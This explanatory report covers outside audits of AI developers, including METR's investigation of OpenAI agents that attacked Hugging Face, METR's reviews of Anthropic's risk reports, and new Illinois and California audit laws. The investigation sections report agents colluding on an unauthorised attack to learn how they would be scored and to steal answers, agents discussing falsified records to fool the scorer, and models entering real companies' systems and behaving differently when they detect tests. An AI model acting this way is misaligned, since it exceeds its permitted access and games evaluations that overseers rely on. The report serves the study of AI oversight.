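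OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the text.

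### What the investigators found

The investigation supplemented the company's account with an outside reading of the agents' reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them, and secondarily to steal answers. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the channel for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part. Where agents discussed falsifying their records, the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

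OpenAI drew on this work for its own report. The investigators did not see that report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their work. Their involvement is therefore not evidence for anything OpenAI wrote about its security or its remedies.

### Free computing and an OpenAI model as reader

METR refused payment from OpenAI, as its policy requires, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. This is less tempting than the fees that compromised pollution auditors in Gujarat, because METR could spend it only on OpenAI's models. But the investigators could not have read the records in time without this free use, so OpenAI influenced how much they could do as well as what they could ask. In this case OpenAI was generous, and raised the limit on how fast the investigators could process text from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of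 text) a minute.

Another difficulty was that the investigators relied on the company's own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand.

The investigators did catch some errors. The model left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second copy of the model review the episode, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying. They did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have detected it.

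Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Nobody could have read so much material in six days, so the realistic alternative was a different model. Another developer's model might have had its own faults, but the investigators would have known to look where the two models disagreed. OpenAI might have objected to sending transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers instead.

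### Whether the terms allowed independence

A critic can fairly object that an investigation is not independent if the company under investigation sets the dates, must agree to the questions, supplies the records and can delete passages. The investigators partly concede this. They write that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outside investigations of future incidents. They say these considerations affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction.

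They reply that they stand by their substantive claims, that OpenAI was very forthcoming, and that the exercise sets a strong precedent. The record supports them on access, since OpenAI twice supplied more data after they criticised the data they had. But their admission shows why refusing payment does not guarantee independence, since an auditor who takes no fee may still want to be invited back. Readers have good reason to trust the report's account of what the agents did, but should not treat its lack of comment on OpenAI's conduct as approval.

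### Anthropic's argument that the risk was low

In its October 2026 review of Anthropic, METR judged an argument about events that had not happened, whereas the investigators at OpenAI reconstructed a past event.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered February to July 2026. Anthropic concluded that there was a low risk of a catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous rating was "very low".

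Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent many of the possible harms. A simplified version of the argument shows how much can depend on one part. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, be able to carry them out, and get past the safeguards. The figures below are invented, and each assumes that the conditions to its left hold.

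| Who is judging | Harmful aims | Capable of a catastrophe | Safeguards fail | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 2% | 0.1% | 20% | 1 in 250,000 |
| Reviewer, current model | 10% | 0.1% | 80% | 1 in 12,500 |
| Reviewer, more capable model | 10% | 10% | 80% | 1 in 125 |

The reviewer trusts the model's aims and the safeguards much less than the company does, but both can call the current risk low because the model's capabilities are still too limited. They may disagree about the next model if it is more capable.

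METR reached a similar position. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave a best guess that the risk was low, based mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

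The second criticism is more serious for future models. If a method would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, readers learn very little from the rating. Anthropic acknowledged some of the same weaknesses. Its listed limitations include that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow, and that they may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

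A model that detects a test may behave well only during the test. The research lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that models behave differently depending on who they infer is asking. A safety assessment therefore needs evidence from ordinary use as well as from tests.

### Evidence the public could not see

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the wider access that Anthropic announced that month. They could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion, but not whether Anthropic had described the evidence accurately and completely, so in auditing terms the review provides a low level of assurance.

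Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes to the wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments, but says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks before publication. An author who expects a company to use its veto may write a milder review, but the strong criticism in this one is evidence that the veto right had little effect.

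The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. These led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version had therefore given readers too favourable an impression of the monitoring, whether or not Anthropic intended that. METR could tell readers that the withheld evidence was unfavourable, which is one of the most useful things an outside reviewer can do, but readers still could not judge for themselves how much weaker the monitoring was.

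Outside review may also have improved Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, on the risks of letting AI automate AI research, and did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. METR then issued an updated review that accounted for Anthropic's planned changes to the report. Better reasoning in a report makes a mistaken conclusion easier to spot, although it does not make the model safer.

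Preparing records for METR had a more concrete benefit. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered real companies' systems during tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

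Anthropic might have noticed the gap eventually without METR. But the episode shows that a company's honest disclosure can be incomplete, and that having to hand over the records gives its staff a reason to look again.

### Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going much further. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he asked every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety practices and kept its promises, and would report incidents. They would also help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei considered this access the key step in verifying any agreement to slow AI development. He compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.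 He committed Anthropic to the proposal whether or not other developers followed.

In October, after signing the White House accord, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace in its offices. Anthropic said evaluators could see information too sensitive to release and then publish their conclusions.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto those conclusions. That is an improvement on the terms of the misalignment review, but Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

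Two METR reports published on 5 November show how much the right to redact can matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

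The companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. But because of the redactions, outsiders cannot judge whether METR or Anthropic is right about the threshold.

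The table compares the terms of METR's three main reviews.

| Subject of the review | What METR examined | What the company could do | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, August | About 1,300 transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, nine staff | Redact non-public information | Limited quotations and removed some details of the main model |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal report | Veto or redact | Neither |
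| AI research at Anthropic, November | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | Removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The public did not see more evidence when METR had more access. METR had the least access in the October review, which was the only one the company did not cut. In November METR knew far more, but readers had to take more of its reasoning on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain, so a second evaluator with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

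### Objections to METR as a check on Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do what Amodei proposed. On independence, the essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges points out that a financial auditor who had dated or lived with someone under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's published conditions for evaluators rule out shareholdings and financial dependence, but friendship is harder to regulate.

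People also move between the two organisations. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, announced a move from Anthropic to METR in September. A former employee knows where to look and which answers to doubt, and Benton was openly critical, writing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. But a former employee may also bring loyalties and assumptions from the old job, which raises the usual worry about capture, where an overseer comes to share the outlook of those it oversees. The field is so small that METR would struggle to find experts with no ties to any developer, but it could at least keep people who recently left a developer off reviews of that developer.

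SE Gyges goes further, calling the proposal so suspicious that it "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". METR's later work makes this harder to believe. In October and November, METR published two disagreements with Anthropic on central questions, and an evaluator chosen to provide cover would probably have been more accommodating.

The objection about authority is much stronger. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and SE Gyges notes that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR's reviews also gave it no power to delay a model or order a repair. METR acknowledged a similar weakness in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but METR said it had not designed the exercise to provide robust accountability.

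Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has similarly said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

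If an audit is a check against a stated standard, METR's reviews of Anthropic are only partly audits. The question about the early warning threshold comes closest to an audit, because Anthropic had set its own standard. Whether misalignment poses a "low" risk requires expert judgement, and no amount of access will make it measurable. Cotra's remedy is to publish more of the evidence so that other researchers can criticise it and develop standards, whereas the November redactions reduced what was published.

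Letting a second, separately chosen evaluator see the redacted evidence and publish its own conclusion would partly solve this problem. It would protect trade secrets while showing readers whether another evaluator interpreted the evidence the same way as METR. Anthropic said in October that it was in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. To serve as a check on METR, a new evaluator would need to examine the same evidence and reach its conclusion before seeing METR's.

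## The audit laws of 2026 and the standards they leave open

METR examined OpenAI and Anthropic because both companies agreed to it. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California followed in September with two laws on who may carry out AI audits. None of the three laws defines how safe a model must be.

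### A yearly audit in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires audits only of large frontier developers, defined as companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trained an equally powerful model with investors' money would not need an audit until its revenue passed that threshold. Still, companies have less room to exempt themselves under these thresholds than under New York City's hiring law, which covers a tool only if the employer gives it enough weight in hiring decisions.

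A company that meets the definition must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with Section 10 of the act. This duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first meets the definition, whichever is later.

Section 10 requires the company to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

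The framework must cover ten topics, including the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of using its models internally. The company must also publish a report with each new model, justify any material change to the framework within 30 days, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use.

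The company sets its own thresholds, which limits what the audit can show. Suppose a developer promises to test each new model's knowledge of biological weapons and to withhold any model that answers more than 60% of the questions correctly. An auditor can check that the company ran the test and followed its own rule. But the act does not require the auditor to judge whether 60% is a sensible limit. The company could raise it to 80%, publish a justification and pass the next audit with a more dangerous model.

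The audit also does not cover duties in other parts of the act, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and protecting whistleblowers. The framework must describe how the company responds to incidents, so an auditor would probably examine that procedure, but the auditor does not have to confirm that the company reported every incident to the state.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and no official has to approve the choice. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting services, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron. The act also doesn't limit how many years in a row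 a developer may keep the same auditor.

### Access, publication and penalties in Illinois

The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act does not mention interviewing staff or running tests on a model, so auditors may have to negotiate for both.

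The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must post a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe in general terms what it removed and why. It also sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. These officials could therefore lack the evidence behind the auditor's main conclusions, like readers of METR's November reviews of Anthropic. The company must keep the full report while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward,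 so the attorney general might still obtain it in a lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the audit and framework duties. A company that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A $3 million penalty is about 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the audit rule covers, and trivial for the largest. Still, an auditor's finding that a company broke its framework is evidence of a violation, whereas New York City's audit law doesn't prohibit a poor impact ratio.

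### California's verifiers and registered auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 creates an official status for expert auditors, and AB 1405 a public register of auditors. Neither requires AI companies to be audited. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) points out that California's earlier law on frontier developers and New York's don't require audits either.

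Under the first law, set out in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop the application requirements, the criteria, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The law sets no date for the first designation.

The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical experts, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on its conclusions. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, so two verifiers could examine the same model differently unless the agency's criteria make their methods more similar. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers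 from competing AI companies. The engineers will know what is practical, but their employers have an interest in lenient criteria.

From 1 January 2029, the second law will require anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to be registered, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Uninvited tests of a product's outputs, like *Gender Shades*, probably fall outside that definition.

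The law has four main rules on conflicts of interest:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie to the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit doesn't count as one.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
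- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor who hopes to be hired has a reason to be lenient.

Licensed accountants automatically satisfy these rules if they follow their own profession's standards. This saves accounting firms from complying with two sets of rules, but it exempts them from the law's specific requirement that an audit team have the specialist expertise the work requires. Accountants' standards do require professional competence, but they were written mostly for financial work.

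Registration is weak evidence of an auditor's quality. An auditor supplies its contact details, certifications, operating procedure and a description of up to 500 words, and AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to test the auditor's ability. The agency may investigate complaints and remove auditors who break the rules. Auditors must report any material gaps in their evidence or access, which would help readers judge how much assurance an audit provides. But the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

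Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how a state agency could license independent verification organisations. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that helped lawmakers with the Illinois and California measures.

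### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

The European Union relies more on companies' own checks for hiring and credit software, both of which its AI Act classes as high-risk. The hiring category includes tools used to target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates, or decide on promotions and dismissals. The credit category covers tools that assess whether a person is likely to repay, but not those that detect fraud.

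Before selling such a tool, its maker must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the product meets the act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Makers of hiring and credit tools, such as HireVue and Upstart, would assess their own products, with no outside auditor. The EU had planned to apply these duties from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, the duties apply from 2 August 2028.

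Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues object in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (2024) that the AI Act gives researchers and civil society no right to the data or models they would need to check a maker's claims. The Act's self-assessment covers more than New York City's bias audit, but applicants in New York can at least read the audit results if the employer publishes them.

### What Europe's platform audits found

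The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The audits check whether each service complies with its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks it poses to society. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor.

Of the 19 services audited in 2024, only Wikipedia had no negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, 19 of the 21 services that had published reports by early December 2025 received a negative opinion.

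Yet auditors found full compliance with most individual duties. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026) reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds, while negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. The two sets of figures are compatible because a single failed duty can make a platform's overall opinion negative. If a platform had 50 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would have about a 95% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.94⁵⁰).

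The platforms may have improved, or their auditors may have become more lenient. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, 17 kept the same auditor. In labour audits of factories, auditors who returned to a site recorded slightly fewer violations. KPMG is also one of the firms that audit the platforms.

Some of the audits appear to have been shallow. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that the Big Four accounting firms left out duties that the European Commission was investigating, which were often the most important ones. It also criticised auditors for "hollow" criteria that avoided interpreting the law. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms' duties on influencer advertising and found that all eight passed, although their auditors interpreted the duty differently and tested it with different degrees of rigour.

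The social media platform X is the best case for comparing an auditor's judgement with the regulator's. The consultancy FTI Consulting completed its first audit of X on 27 August 2024, according to X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024). Unlike the Big Four, FTI examined duties that were under investigation, and it found no evidence that X had assessed its risks "in a robust and effective way".

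FTI was more favourable about another duty, giving outside researchers access to public data. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* reported that FTI reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X complied, while the Commission accused X in preliminary charges of failing to comply. The Commission upheld this charge in its *Commission Decision* (2025) of 5 December and fined X €120 million for this and two other breaches. This was the first fine on a very large platform under the act, according to Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026).

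FTI was therefore stricter than its competitors on one duty and more lenient than the regulator on another. The leniency probably arose because a company can have a procedure for granting researchers access and still turn them away. An auditor could test for this by following a sample of real applications from start to finish.

X then replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, whose audit report is dated 1 September 2025 (X, 2025). DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) notes that AliExpress was the only other service to change auditors between the two rounds. X may have had reasons other than FTI's criticism, and one case can't show that auditors lose clients by criticising them. But European law let a platform drop an auditor that had criticised it, and the Illinois act would too.

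### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of a positive audit opinion also need to know how much the auditor took on trust. In their January 2026 proposal for frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors can state this in a standard way.

| Level | Access and assumptions | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly judges a particular system | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
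| AAL-2 | The auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still less on trust and examines the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

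Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent working inside the company. At the lowest level, an auditor might read the monitoring policy and test the monitor on examples the company supplies. At the second level, the auditor might also interview engineers and choose which records to inspect. At the highest level, the auditor would have to establish that the company was not running agents on computers it had kept out of the records. Data on how the company allocates its computing power would help, but nobody yet has a reliable way to prove that such data are complete.

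By this measure, METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment risk, which relied on the company's own report, resembles AAL-1. METR's November review of AI research, which drew on extensive internal data, was probably closer to AAL-2.

Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold. The conclusions would lapse once those conditions were no longer met. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, and automated checks would track fast-changing parts of the system between reviews.

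Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit to oversee auditors, modelled on the board that inspects US financial auditors. It could discipline auditors, for example by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards. They also call for tiered certificates and endorsements in particular specialities, since an expert in cybersecurity may know little about biological weapons. In its *Position Statement*, the think tank interface similarly asks the EU's AI Office to accredit independent assessors.

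### The state laws against the proposals

The Illinois act adopts more of the proposal than the California laws do, but it has no body to oversee the auditors.

| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| Audit the whole company's safety practices | Every year, for catastrophic risks only | No duty to have an audit |
| Give the auditor deep access | All "reasonably necessary" materials | No right of access, but the auditor must report gaps |
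| Prevent conflicts of interest | No financial interest in either direction | Four main rules, with an exemption for accountants |
| Review again after major changes | No such duty | No such duty |
| Communicate the results clearly | Redacted report within 30 days | Report to the company only |
| Oversee the auditors | No such body | An agency can remove auditors from the register or end a verifier's designation |

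Neither state requires auditors to declare an assurance level. An Illinois auditor must describe its methods and the information it reviewed, so a careful reader could estimate the level. But most customers and journalists would find a standard label easier to understand.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Illinois's law addresses the first danger fairly well, because the framework must cover models that a company uses only internally, the setting in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

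The Illinois act's audit covers only catastrophic risks, which excludes a chatbot that encourages self-harm or a hiring model that rejects disabled applicants. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors also consider addiction and self-harm. A broader audit would take longer and need more kinds of expertise, so starting with catastrophes is defensible if other laws cover the rest. But the AI Act lets the makers of hiring tools assess their own products, and New York City's audits cover only some hiring tools and measure little beyond bias by race and sex.

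### Objections and replies

There may be too few qualified auditors. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, Illinois left about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. DSIT, the British government's technology department, lists skills, quality and access to information among the obstacles to outside checks in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. Many assessors are also small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they examine, according to Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI*.

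The revenue threshold makes this less of a problem in Illinois, since only a few companies will need an audit. Small specialist groups could also work together or as subcontractors to larger firms, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. The remaining risk is that a large accounting firm hires one or two AI experts, meets the act's loosely worded competence test and wins the contract because the developer already knows the firm.

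Others fear that audits will become a box-ticking exercise. Citizen Portal reported that opponents of AB 1405 wanted California to develop objective standards for auditors before it created a register. The final timetable partly meets this demand, because the criteria for verifiers are due a year before the register. However, those criteria apply only to auditors who seek the special status. AB 1405 requires other auditors to use "widely recognized industry standards" where suitable ones exist, but few exist for frontier models.

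Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, replies in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that financial auditing also acquired its standards, licences and oversight over decades, usually after crises. This is a fair argument for starting before the standards are complete, but it is less reassuring about the first few years, when a weak audit may look as official as a good one. The European audits suggest that auditors without detailed criteria will interpret the same duty differently, and that companies will pass under most of those interpretations.

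A third concern is that companies could use an official seal to escape liability. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a legal presumption in an early version of SB 813 that could have protected developers of certified models in court. The legislature removed the presumption, and under the signed law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Illinois likewise leaves existing legal remedies intact.

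A developer could still use an audit to argue that it took reasonable care. A jury might give that argument too much weight, particularly if the state had designated the auditor. But an injured person could point to the limits the auditor had to disclose, or to recommendations the company ignored. Because an honest audit could also help the injured person, companies have another reason to prefer an auditor who writes down very little.

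Congress could override the state laws. Newsom called for national rules when he signed the California bills, and many companies would rather follow one law than several. The Illinois act lets a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's if the federal requirements for outside audits and incident reports are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that then breaks the federal rule also violates the Illinois act, so the state's attorney general can still seek penalties.

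The White House accord would probably not qualify as such a rule, because it provides for outside auditors but does not require anyone to use them. The Illinois provision also offers no protection against a weaker federal law that expressly replaces state rules. Such a law could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one begins in 2028.
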